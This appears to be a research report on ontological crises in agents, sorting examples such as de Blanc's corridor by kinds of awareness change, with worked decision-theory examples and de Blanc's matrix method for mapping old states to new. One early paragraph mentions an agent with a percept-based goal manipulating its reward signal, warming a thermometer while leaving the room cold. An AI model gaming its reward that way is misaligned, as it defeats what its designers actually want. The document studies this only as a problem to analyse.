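# Ontological crises sorted by kind of awareness change: the corridor, diamonds, copied persons and happiness

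## What is an ontological crisis, and what are the three kinds of awareness change?

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal refers to one model of the world, but it has come to believe a different model in which the goal's terms may have no clear meaning. An agent's "ontology" here is the set of states or entities it uses to model the world. On the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, the term covers people as well as machines. The wiki's human example is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims based on that faith have become obsolete, or even nonsensical.

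Most of the discussion concerns artificial agents, because somebody has to write down what such an agent should pursue. De Blanc (2011) gave an early formal treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He hoped to open the subject and called his own solution ad hoc. Economists and philosophers have studied a related subject, unawareness, which concerns agents who discover possibilities they had never considered. They distinguish several ways a set of possibilities can change. The two subjects have developed mostly separately, so the standard examples of ontological crisis do not come classified by kind of awareness change. Classifying them is worthwhile because some changes may leave an old goal nearly intact while others leave little of it.

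### Goals that depend on a model

Decision theorists usually represent a goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each state in an ontology a number for how well that state serves the goal. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's first ontology, the utility function is a map U: O₀ → ℝ, defined only on those states. Suppose the agent replaces O₀ with a new ontology O₁. The agent can still predict what its actions will bring about, probably better than before, but its utility function assigns no numbers to the outcomes it predicts. Until it translates the function to O₁, it cannot plan towards its goal.

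De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The utility of a state depends on the temperature, which depends on how the atoms move. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new ontology may not refer to them at all. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, so a translation exists in this case. But the agent's original utility function doesn't include that translation, so somebody or some procedure has to supply it.

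An agent that never changed its ontology would avoid this problem, but de Blanc argues that it would not be very powerful. He also notes that programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they can inspect and understand the states. This is usually possible for an ontology they designed, but often impossible for one the agent learned from experience. A capable agent is therefore likely to replace the ontology in which people were able to state its goal.

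### Why not define the goal over percepts?

One way around the problem is to define the agent's utility function over sequences of percepts, the signals that arrive at its sensors. The set of possible sequences stays the same however the agent revises its view of what causes the percepts, so the utility function would survive any change of theory. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, has a goal of this kind, since one part of its input is a reward signal and it chooses its actions to make that reward as large as possible. Reinforcement guides people and animals in a similar way, though only in part.

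de Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He also notes that the agent may seek to manipulate the system that produces the signal. The temperature agent shows the difficulty well enough. If its goal is a certain reading on a thermometer, it can succeed by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold. The retreat to percepts thus buys a goal that is always well defined at the price of swapping it for another one.

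The escape also works only while the agent's sensors stay the same, a limit de Blanc does not pursue. His analysis assumes fixed sensors and motors, and he lists their replacement among the open problems. An agent that acquires a new sense organ would face the same question on a smaller scale, about which of its new percepts count as good.

### Expansion and refinement

If goals should refer to the world, it matters how an agent's view of the world can change. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021), a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, counts an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness in this sense is broad. It includes early industrialists, who lacked the science to conceive of a global greenhouse effect, and a person who simply forgets to think about her health when choosing a career.

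In the example, you rent an apartment and wonder whether to buy one instead. You have heard that the rent might go up, and your main concern is whether you will be able to cover your expenses. At first you consider two actions, renting and buying, and whether or not the rent will rise. The four resulting possibilities form your possibility space, the set of mutually exclusive ways the world might be that you can take into account.

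Then you realize that the owner might sell the apartment, which would leave you without a home if you had kept renting. This possibility is incompatible with both of the earlier ones about the rent, which remain. Steele and Stefánsson call this change an expansion. Next you hear speculation that the central bank will raise interest rates. For simplicity, they assume that the interest rate affects you only if you buy. You now split each possibility in which you buy into one with a higher interest rate and one with the same or a lower rate. This change is a refinement, because it divides some of the old possibilities more finely without adding a new one alongside them.

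| Stage | If you rent | If you buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Rent higher; rent same or lower | Rent higher; rent same or lower | 4 |
| After you realize the owner might sell (expansion) | The same two, plus apartment sold | The same two, plus apartment sold | 6 |
| After you realize the interest rate might change (refinement) | The same three | Each of the three splits in two | 9 |

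A single realization can also do both, if you think of the sale and the interest rate together. Steele and Stefánsson treat realizations that do only one as the basic cases.

Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's values as given and say little about them, and the example shows why they can. Your goal of making ends meet still applies to the new possibilities, so you know at once that losing your home would be bad. The possibility space has changed twice without causing an ontological crisis. Such a change becomes a crisis only when the goal refers to things that the change disturbs.

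### How this differs from ordinary learning

Most learning doesn't change the possibility space. Suppose you start with a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 in a higher rent and 0.4 in the same or a lower one. Your landlord then writes to announce an increase. In Bayesian theory, the standard theory of rational belief, you revise by conditionalization, which means that after learning A, your credence in any proposition B becomes P(A & B) / P(A). Your credence in a higher rent rises to 1, and your credence in the alternative falls to 0. You still have the same four possibilities, with different credences.

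The same rule cannot introduce the sale of the apartment as a new possibility, because you had no credence in it to revise before you thought of it. Setting that earlier credence to zero does not help, since P(A & sold) can never exceed P(sold), so no evidence A would raise it. Conditionalizing on the sale itself would mean dividing by zero. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, therefore confines the classical theory to agents who are aware of all their options and of every possibility relevant to evaluating them. Alignment researchers have met the same limit in work on agents that choose their policies using their original beliefs. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats revision after a growth of awareness as specifying a new prior over the new set of possibilities, and distinguishes this from conditionalizing.

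Unlike ordinary learning, an awareness change alters the possibility space itself, whether or not anyone expected it. Ordinary learning can also come as a surprise. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who has already allowed for a drought in her plans but did not expect to find out about it before acting. When she does find out, she can conditionalize as usual, because a drought was already among the possibilities she had considered.

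### Where the two labels come from

The distinction goes back to *Reverse Bayesianism* (working paper 2010, final version 2013), by the economists Karni and Vierø. They build the possibility space from the acts and consequences a person considers feasible. A state specifies the consequence each act would have, so with two acts and two consequences there are 2² = 4 conceivable states.

In this construction, if the person discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states: the original four and five new ones in which at least one act has the new consequence. Karni and Vierø's examples include syphilis, which Europeans had not known as a possible result of sexual intercourse before the discovery of the New World. If the person instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each of the original four splits in two according to the new act's consequence. The invention of sound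 recording is one of their examples of a new act.

Karni and Vierø themselves speak of an expanding state space in both cases, though they note that after a new act is discovered, an old state becomes an event that needs partitioning. Piermont, in *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), reads Karni and Vierø as offering two distinct ways to become more aware, refinement and expansion. The philosopher Richard Bradley took up the problem in the published version of his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Steele and Stefánsson gave the labels the form in the table above, in both their book and an article.

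*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* uses a second example, about a film whose language and genre you do not know. You think it might be in French or German, and that it might be a thriller or a comedy. Realizing that the language might be easy or difficult refines these possibilities, while realizing that the film might be a drama expands them.

All these authors used the distinction to address a question about belief. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule, reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between your credences in the old possibilities the same when your awareness grows. If you come to give the sale of the apartment a credence of 0.2, the original 0.6 and 0.4 shrink to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps them at three to two. Bradley endorsed a version of the rule. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argued that Bradley's general version fails and that no plausible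 restriction repairs it, and Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement. The labels can be used whether or not the rule is right. But they were devised to sort changes by their effect on credences, and nobody in this line of work set out to sort them by their effect on goals.

### Reconceptualization

In an expansion, the old possibilities remain, and in a refinement, an agent can recover them by merging the finer ones. Some changes fit neither description. In a reconceptualization, new concepts replace old ones, so some new possibilities don't correspond to any single old one and aren't simply additions.

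Relativity provides an example. For a nineteenth-century physicist, two flashes of light at distant places either happen at the same moment or do not. Special relativity adds a third situation, in which the flashes are so far apart in space and so close in time that no signal could travel from one to the other. Some observers will then correctly judge them simultaneous, and others, moving differently, will correctly judge that they are not. This situation corresponds to neither of the old possibilities. It also cannot simply be added to them, because they were supposed to cover every case and because simultaneity now depends on the observer. An agent with the goal of setting off both flashes at the same moment would now have to decide which observer's judgment of simultaneity to use.

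The literature on unawareness classifies the arrival of special relativity differently. Steele and Stefánsson treat it as an expansion, in which physicists add a theory to the list of theories they entertain. Karni and Vierø discuss the finding that light from a moving flashlight travels no faster than other light, and they do not count it as a growth of awareness in their sense. Physicists could already conceive of this outcome but believed it impossible, so the discovery establishes a new link between a known act and a known consequence. Both treatments are reasonable for the question of how confident a physicist should be, but neither addresses what the physicist should do with a goal about simultaneity. This report applies the definition to classify that goal's predicament as a reconceptualization, which neither work does.

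The third label therefore has a weaker standing than the other two. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that awareness can change in more complicated ways, for instance by deleting or retracting possibilities, but they set such cases aside. Their formal model only allows an agent to add basic propositions to those she already has, so it excludes retraction, in which she drops an old possibility because nothing in the new ontology corresponds to it. They do give an example close to retraction, which they credit to Sven Ove Hansson. A person who believed in homeopathy discovers that it has at most a psychological effect, and she no longer counts it among her alternative physical treatments. They suggest that dropping a concept may be part of rational learning in such cases, and leave the matter for future work. Retraction alone is also less than reconceptualization, since the former believer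 need not acquire a new concept.

Two other papers divide the subject differently, but neither supplies the missing category. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) distinguishes three types of growth, using the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or poetry. The person may realize that it could be a hardback or a paperback (orthogonal growth), that poetry could be in prose or verse (internal growth), or that it could be a collection of short stories (lateral growth). In the terms used above, the first two are refinements and the third is an expansion. De Canson adds that these distinctions do not hold under closer theorizing, since she would model every case as a refinement by using a catch-all, a proposition that stands for every possibility the agent has not thought of. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates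 two stages within a single growth of awareness, not kinds of growth.

The closest idea to reconceptualization comes from research on science education. *Using resource graphs to represent conceptual change* lists "conceptual extension" and "conceptual exchange" among the types of conceptual change, and connects the field's classic theory, which concerns change within a single learner, to the paradigm shifts described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Conceptual exchange seems close to reconceptualization, but the research is about how a learner moves from one conception to another, while sorting ontological crises requires stating how the possibilities before the change relate to those after it.

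So reconceptualization is best understood as a name for the cases left over once expansions, refinements and plain retractions are removed. These cases may have little in common, so calling an example a reconceptualization tells us less about it than calling it a refinement. The word "replacement" is not enough to pick them out, because Steele and Stefánsson hold that every growth of awareness, even the discovery that a film might be a drama, is best conceived as the replacement of one possibility space by an entirely new one. The distinguishing feature of the third kind has to be that some new possibilities don't match any single old one. A formal test can make this precise by checking whether each new state leads back to one old state.

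Four examples of ontological crises are candidates for this sorting. In the first, from de Blanc, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. In the second, an agent wants to make as much diamond as possible, understands diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms, and learns that atoms have parts. In the third, an agent has goals about persons, and it becomes possible to copy a person or run a person's mind on a computer. In the fourth, an agent wants to make people happy and comes to describe them in the terms of neuroscience, where nothing may correspond neatly to the word "happiness".

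## How can one tell which kind of change a case is?

Sorting a case requires comparing the states in the agent's old ontology with those in its new one. The comparison uses a backward map, which assigns to a state in the new ontology the corresponding state in the old one. Writers on unawareness have developed most of what is needed to construct such a map.

### How new states lead back to old ones

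Each of Karni and Vierø's states is defined explicitly by the consequence of each act. With two acts, f and g, and two consequences, x and y, there are four states, each written as a pair. For example, (x, y) is the state in which f leads to x and g leads to y.

After you discover a third act, h, each of the eight states has a third entry, and deleting that entry gives an old state. For example, (x, y, x) and (x, y, y) both become (x, y). If you instead discover a third consequence, z, there are nine states, and the four without z are the old ones. The other five, such as (x, z) and (z, z), correspond to no old state because they contain z.

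Both discoveries can happen at once. Three acts and three consequences then give 3³ = 27 states. Deleting the entry for h turns 12 of them into the four old states, three for each. In the other 15, f or g leads to z, so they match no old state.

Steele and Stefánsson work with propositions instead of acts. For them, a possibility assigns true or false to each of the agent's basic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or "not" ("the film is French" is one). They leave out any assignment the agent regards as inconsistent, such as one where the film is both French and German. They classify a growth of awareness by the number of possibilities and the length of each, which is how many basic propositions are true in it. When the number of possibilities rises, the change is a refinement if at least some of them get longer and an expansion if none do. "French and thriller" and "French and drama"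 both have length two, so thinking of dramas expands the space. "French, thriller and difficult" has length three, so thinking of difficulty refines it.

The criterion works for pure cases but misses mixed ones. Suppose you realize at the same time that the film might be a drama and that its language might be easy or difficult. Your four possibilities become twelve, all longer than before. By length this is simply a refinement, even though no earlier possibility allowed for a drama. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson add that a pure refinement leaves no possibility common to the old and new spaces. Their own example of renting or buying violates this condition, because the interest rate splits only the possibilities in which you buy. The article's simpler wording is therefore safer.

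These definitions also yield a backward map, although Steele and Stefánsson do not spell it out. The map takes a new possibility and drops every proposition the agent did not have before, which leaves an assignment of true or false to the old propositions. If the agent used to regard that assignment as consistent, the new possibility maps to it. For example, "French, thriller and difficult" maps to "French and thriller". Dropping "drama" from "French and drama" leaves a film that is French but neither a thriller nor a comedy. The agent used to think every film was one or the other, so this possibility maps to nothing.

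In their work on games between players who differ in awareness, the economists Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use an explicit map between spaces. As Steele and Stefánsson describe it, each richer space has a surjective projection onto a poorer one. Every richer state maps to exactly one poorer state, and every poorer state has at least one richer state mapped to it, sometimes several. The discovery of a third act fits this description. The discovery of a third consequence does not, because five of the nine states would have no corresponding state in the poorer space. So a projection of this kind models refinement, and one can find the other kinds of change by asking how it might fail.

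### Four questions about the backward map

If each new state has exactly one old counterpart, and each old state has exactly one new counterpart, the new ontology is only the old one under different names. An awareness change must break this one-to-one correspondence somewhere, and there are four ways it can do so.

| Question about the backward map | If yes | Example | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
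| Does some new state lead back to no old state? | Expansion | A third consequence | The new state has no number |
| Do several new states lead back to the same old state? | Refinement | A third act | Each new state takes over the old number |
| Is there an old state to which no new state leads back? | Retraction | Homeopathy as a physical treatment | The old number falls out of use |
| Does some new state lead back to several old states? | Reconceptualization | Flashes simultaneous only for some observers | The new state has several candidate numbers |

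This four-part test is this report's own synthesis. The questions for expansion and refinement restate distinctions already captured by Karni and Vierø's counts and Steele and Stefánsson's lengths. The question for retraction covers cases that Steele and Stefánsson set aside. The question for reconceptualization can have no counterpart in their framework, because they only add propositions, and ignoring the new propositions therefore always leaves exactly one assignment to the old ones.

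More than one answer can be yes. For the 27 states above, the test returns both expansion and refinement, which is an advantage over counting lengths.

One still has to decide what counts as an old state. If the old ontology contains every conceivable state, the finding about light from a moving flashlight adds nothing to it, as Karni and Vierø hold. If it contains only the states physicists thought possible, the finding is an expansion. For a test about goals, the old states should be the ones the utility function assigns a number to, whatever the agent believed about them.

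A new state can correspond to several old ones for two reasons. Sometimes an old distinction disappears. A physicist who believes in absolute rest distinguishes a universe at rest from one in which everything moves in the same direction at a constant speed, but in a theory without absolute rest these are a single state. In other cases a new concept cuts across the old ones, as when two flashes of light are simultaneous for some observers and not for others. The definition of reconceptualization covers both, so anyone who uses the label should say which they mean.

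How we classify the flashes also depends on the rule of correspondence. If a new state has to match an old one for every observer, flashes that are simultaneous only for some observers match neither "simultaneous" nor "not simultaneous", and the change looks like an expansion. If a match for one observer is enough, they match both. The looser rule fits this case better because "simultaneous" and "not simultaneous" left no room for a third entry, whereas "thriller" and "comedy" covered every film only because you had not thought of another genre.

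### What each answer does to a goal

If a new state s leads back to an old state b(s), the translated utility of s is the utility of that old state, U′(s) = U(b(s)).

This always works with a refinement. Suppose "French and thriller" had a utility of 6 and a credence of 0.3, so it contributed 1.8 to the expected utility of going to the cinema. After you distinguish easy from difficult language, the two resulting possibilities might have credences of 0.2 and 0.1. Each has a utility of 6, so together they still contribute 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

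But the translated utility is the same for both halves, which may be wrong. Steele and Stefánsson's filmgoer speaks poor French and enjoys an easy film more. If an easy French thriller is worth 8 to her and a difficult one 2, then the old utility of 6 was correct only as an average, and only if she would give an easy film a credence of two thirds. The translation alone does not require an agent to revise her utilities, and whether she may do so is a separate question.

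A refinement can also change what an agent should do without changing her utilities. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that the filmgoer considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so once she thinks about language, she becomes confident that the film will be easy to follow. She associates easy language with thrillers, so she also becomes more confident that it will be a thriller. If she cares only about seeing a thriller, her goal stays the same, but she now has more reason to go.

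An expansion adds states to which the agent has assigned no utility. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of ending in one of these states, the plan has no expected utility either. Zero is not a neutral value to fill in. In decision theory, adding the same constant to every utility leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, so an agent who values two old states at 0 and 1 has the same preferences as one who values them at 10 and 11. Giving a new state the value 0 would make it as good as the worse old state for the first agent and far worse than both old states for the second. The agent has to get the missing utility from somewhere else, such as the wording of the goal, if that wording covers the new state.

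A retraction causes no such gap, since every new state still has a number. Someone who ranked a homeopathic remedy first and an ordinary drug second can drop the remedy and choose the drug. But if a goal gives 1 to the retracted state and 0 to all the others, the translated utility is 0 everywhere, and the agent is indifferent between all its plans. This problem is easier to miss than a gap. The believer who loses faith in God may be in this position regarding the aims that depended on that faith.

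When a new state leads back to several old ones, whether the reconceptualization causes an ontological crisis depends on whether the agent's goal assigns those old states different utilities. An agent that only wants two flashes to go off gets the same utility whether or not it treats them as simultaneous, so the reconceptualization is harmless. An agent that wants them to go off together gets a utility of 1 by one observer's judgment and 0 by another's. It could take the average, the lower number or the judgment of an observer at rest relative to itself, but its old utility function gives it no reason to prefer any of these.

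### Two descriptions of one change

So far, each case has come with one set of old states. Mahtani constructed two cases in which there are two sets to choose from. She was attacking reverse Bayesianism, which in symbols requires that

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

for any A and B you were already aware of, with P for your credences before the change and P⁺ for those afterwards.

She introduces the rule with Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather, which might be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and hot or cold. When you realize that it might also be humid or dry, the eight possibilities become sixteen. According to Bradley, you should keep your old credence in cold, cloudy weather and divide it between the humid and dry versions. When you realize instead that it might be misty, the eight become ten, and your old credences shrink in proportion, as they did when you thought of the sale of the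 apartment. A refinement should thus leave your old credences unchanged, while an expansion should preserve only their ratios, so if you sort a change wrongly, you will revise your beliefs wrongly.

In Mahtani's *The Other Tenant*, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and have a credence of 0.5 that the singer is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. You take Bob to be the only tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If "tenant" and "Bob" keep their ratio of one to one, the other tenant gets a credence of zero. Keeping ratios fixed only between mutually exclusive propositions doesn't help. "Landlord" and "tenant" keep their one-to-one ratio, so both stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" keep theirs too, so "Bob" also stays at 0.5 and the other tenant still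 gets zero.

Mahtani next tries a restriction from Steele and Stefánsson, which keeps the rule only for pairs of propositions to which the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant. The restricted rule permits any credences of the form 0.5 − k for the landlord, 0.5 − k for Bob and 2k for the other tenant. If k is one sixth, each gets a third, which seems sensible.

In *The Other Tails*, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same as before, so the restricted rule permits the same pattern. With k at 0.1, heads gets 0.4, the lion gets 0.4 and Stonehenge gets 0.2. You would then give a fair coin a 60 percent chance of landing tails, merely because you became aware of another engraving. Mahtani holds that heads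 and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and that Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's.

| Case | Coarse pair | Fine pair | Pair that should keep its ratio, according to Mahtani |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Other Tenant* | Landlord, tenant | Landlord, Bob | Landlord, Bob |
| *The Other Tails* | Heads, tails | Heads, lion | Heads, tails |

Your starting credences have the same form in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes you already had towards possibilities you were not thinking about. You would be astonished to hear an unknown tenant shouting from the shower if you had often stayed in Bob's cosy flat, but hardly surprised if it were your first visit to what looks like shared housing.

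She also notes in passing that the same change can be a refinement or an expansion depending on how the old states are described, which matters more for sorting changes. The thought of another tenant is a refinement if the old states are "landlord" and "tenant", because it splits "tenant" in two, but an expansion if they are "landlord" and "Bob", because the other tenant is neither. The backward map gives the same classification, since the state in which the other tenant is singing maps back to "tenant" in the first case and to nothing in the second.

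Counting lengths does not settle which kind of change this is, because the result depends on which propositions are basic. If "landlord", "tenant" and "Bob" are all basic propositions, the old possibilities have lengths one and two. The new one, "tenant and other", has length two, so nothing gets longer and the change is an expansion. If "Bob" was not among the old propositions, "tenant" has length one and is replaced by two possibilities of length two, so the change is a refinement. Nor can one model the case as an expansion followed by a refinement, because, as Mahtani points out, there are no two events to separate.

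Suppose one person wants the coin to land tails and another wants to see a lion. Before anybody thinks of Stonehenge, both have the same utility function, which gives 0 to heads and 1 to the other side. You could not tell them apart by their utilities or their choices. Once Stonehenge is a possibility, the person who wants tails should value it at 1, and the person who wants a lion presumably at 0. The old utility function doesn't determine which value to use, so calling the change a refinement amounts to deciding that the goal was about tails.

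Steele and Stefánsson accept that a proposition can be basic in one language and not in another. For example, "French" might be basic for one speaker, while another has a single basic word for "French or German". They do not think this is a defect, because they are modelling the agent's own view of the world, and language shapes that view.

Roussos answers Mahtani by dividing a growth of awareness into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent works out how its new propositions relate to its old ones, including which count as the same. In the second, belief extension, it assigns credences. He argues that a rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and needs the results of the first, and that with those results it can handle cases like Mahtani's. In the flat example, the agent would decide how "tenant" and "Bob" carry over before assigning any credences.

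The same order makes sense for goals, since an agent needs a backward map before it can translate a utility. But Roussos's formal model does not specify how agents identify propositions across the change. He also proposes that they do this conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning the change has not disturbed. That would be of limited use to the person with the coin, because "lion" and "tails" were equivalent before the change, so there may be no earlier reasoning about which of them mattered.

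### Whether every growth of awareness is a refinement

On de Canson's view, every growth of awareness is a refinement, so there are no separate kinds of growth to tell apart. She starts from two commitments of orthodox Bayesianism. The first is that an agent who entertains a proposition also entertains its negation. The second is that the whole possibility space represents what is necessarily true, which does not change when somebody has a new idea. So the recipient of the wrapped book, who has thought of novels and poetry, also entertains the catch-all proposition "neither a novel nor poetry". When she thinks of short stories, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something else still".

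Critics have usually objected that nobody could have a principled credence in a catch-all, since nobody knows what it contains. De Canson replies that you can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. If the book comes from a friend devoted to experimental literature, it is probably not anything as ordinary as a novel. Named theories can also be obscure, as supersymmetry may be to somebody with no training in physics, and that does not make them catch-alls. These replies are convincing, at least about credences.

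Steele and Stefánsson object for a different reason: to understand a proposition that covers all the other ways the world might be, an agent would need some grasp of the complete set of ways, which by assumption she lacks. They also reject the proposal that only the modeller uses the catch-all, with the agent treated as implicitly giving it a credence of zero. They want to describe the agent's own perspective, and some agents do not suspect that they are missing anything. In their book, they accept a more modest catch-all for agents who expect their awareness to grow. It stands for whatever the agent thinks she may have left out, and need not cover everything.

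Much of this disagreement concerns the word "not". In Steele and Stefánsson's model, a negation covers only the other possibilities the agent currently recognizes. If she thinks that every book is a novel or poetry, then "neither a novel nor poetry" is a contradiction for her. For de Canson, the same words cover every remaining possibility, including those the agent has never imagined. A modeller can choose either convention. An advantage of de Canson's is that old propositions never change their meaning, and Steele and Stefánsson call the approach more elegant. Their own convention is closer to what an agent has in mind when she doesn't suspect there are further possibilities.

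Neither side was discussing goals, where the choice has a consequence that it lacks for beliefs. If the catch-all is one of the old states, every new state falls under an old one, so the test never identifies an expansion and no translated utility is ever missing. But when a possibility splits, its credence is divided among the parts, while each part inherits its full utility. If "neither a novel nor poetry" has a credence of 0.2 and a utility of 3, the credence might split into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for the rest, but short stories and a railway timetable would both inherit a utility of 3. The catch-all's utility may have been a fair estimate of how much the recipient would enjoy a surprise, but it is a poor guide to how much she should value each particular surprise.

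If the agent implicitly gave the catch-all a credence of zero, the catch-all's utility contributed nothing to the expected utility of any plan, so any number would have fitted the agent's choices. Treating the catch-all as an old state then turns the expansion into a refinement and makes the translated utility well defined, but not informative. The test should therefore count a catch-all as an old state only when the original goal assigned it a utility of its own, which a list of values for novels and poetry does not do.

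De Canson's approach partly helps with the coin. If the original possibility space had included "tails, but no lion", the person who wants tails and the person who wants a lion would have had different utility functions from the start. But someone would have had to assign that possibility a utility before thinking of Stonehenge. A person can perhaps do this without noticing, through the dispositions Mahtani describes, but the designer of an artificial agent has to write the utility down.

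### What a verdict has to name

Steele and Stefánsson claim, for a technical reason, that growing awareness replaces the whole possibility space, which might seem to leave no room for a backward map. A possibility assigns true or false to each proposition on a list, so when the list gets longer, none of the old assignments is complete. Before you thought of dramas, "French and thriller" assigned no value to "drama", but now it assigns "false". Strictly speaking, the old and new spaces therefore have no member in common, even in an expansion.

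They use this to question whether any credence is safe from a growth of awareness. One fallback is to keep your old credences conditional on things being as you formerly supposed, for instance on the film being a thriller or a comedy. This condition restricts you to the region of the new space where every state has an old counterpart under the backward map. In a refinement that region is the entire new space, so the condition has no effect and the fallback commits you to reverse Bayesianism again. Steele and Stefánsson reject the fallback for refinements and leave open whether it holds for expansions.

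If the test applied the replacement claim literally, every change would be a complete retraction combined with a complete expansion, since no old state would survive and no new state would have a counterpart. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this in their examples by describing each possibility through the propositions true in it, so "French and thriller" appears in both the old and new spaces. But this is already a rule for matching old states to new ones, and other rules are available.

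Anyone classifying a change therefore has to specify the description they are using: the old states, the new states and the rule that links them. Calling the thought of the Stonehenge coin a refinement is incomplete, because it can be a refinement relative to heads and tails and also an expansion relative to heads and lion. To judge what happens to a goal, the old states should be the ones in which the goal is expressed. If the goal fits two descriptions equally well, people who disagree about the label may agree entirely about the change but disagree about what the agent originally wanted.

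## Which kind is de Blanc's corridor?

The corridor is the easiest of the four examples to examine, because de Blanc wrote down the old states, the new states and a rule linking them, all in numbers. The agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor of four squares, then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. Its sensor reads left end, right end or neither.

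De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should still go to the right end. He allows, as a slight stretch, that it might stop one square short because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him. He wanted a systematic procedure that would get this right, and he used the corridor to test it.

### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc's procedure applies to finite state models, whose states are hidden from the agent. At each step the agent acts, and the model enters a state whose probability depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a reading whose probability depends only on the current state.

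Matrices describe all of this. For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column for each current state, listing the probabilities of the next states. A single output matrix A has one column for each state, listing the probabilities of the readings. For the four-square corridor, the matrix for moving right and the output matrix are:

```
       0 0 0 0           1 0 0 0
T₀ᴿ =  1 0 0 0     A₀ =  0 1 1 0
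       0 1 0 0           0 0 0 1
       0 0 1 1
```

The third column of T₀ᴿ has its 1 in the fourth row, because moving right from square 3 leads to square 4. The second and third columns of A₀ are identical, so the agent can tell squares 2 and 3 apart only by moving. In the five-square model, three squares look alike. Both models have the same actions and readings.

### How the method finds a map

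De Blanc's backward map, φ, is stochastic, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states rather than a single old state. The translated utility U∘φ of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc sets out three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure under different names, φ should match the names. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a matching. He supports the third requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other.

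To make "nearly" precise, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new, which need not be a true inverse. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, where two systems bisimulate each other if each can match the other's steps. If you translate a new state into the old ontology with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back with φ⁻¹, you should get something close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also give similar readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

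De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives a penalty for using one probability distribution, q, to approximate another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The penalty is zero when p and q are the same. In the corridor each action has only one possible result, so p gives that outcome a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to −log q for that outcome. The penalty is 1 bit if the approximation gives the true outcome a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gives it one quarter, and infinite if it gives it zero.

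For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the penalties column by column. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two output terms here follow de Blanc's prose. His printed formula also puts φ⁻¹ in front of A₀, but in the corridor a 5 × 4 matrix can't be multiplied by a 3 × 4 one.

### The map for the corridor

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, maps that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

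| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old and new end squares match, as do the squares next to them. The new middle square divides almost equally between the two old interior squares. In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle square with probability 0.270. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle square with probability 0.283.

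The middle square is split between old squares 2 and 3 because it behaves like a different one depending on which way the agent moves. Moving right from it leads to the square beside the right end, as moving right from old square 2 did. Moving left leads to the square beside the left end, as moving left from old square 3 did. If φ gives old square 2 a share s of the middle square and old square 3 the rest, the true result has probability 0.715s when the agent moves right and 0.715(1 − s) when it moves left. The sum of the two penalties is smallest when s is one half.

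Even so, the four-square model, translated back, poorly predicts what happens when the agent moves right from the middle square. It gives a probability of 0.142 for staying in the middle, 0.360 for square 4 and 0.496 for square 5. The agent actually moves to square 4, so the log loss for this prediction is about 1.5 bits.

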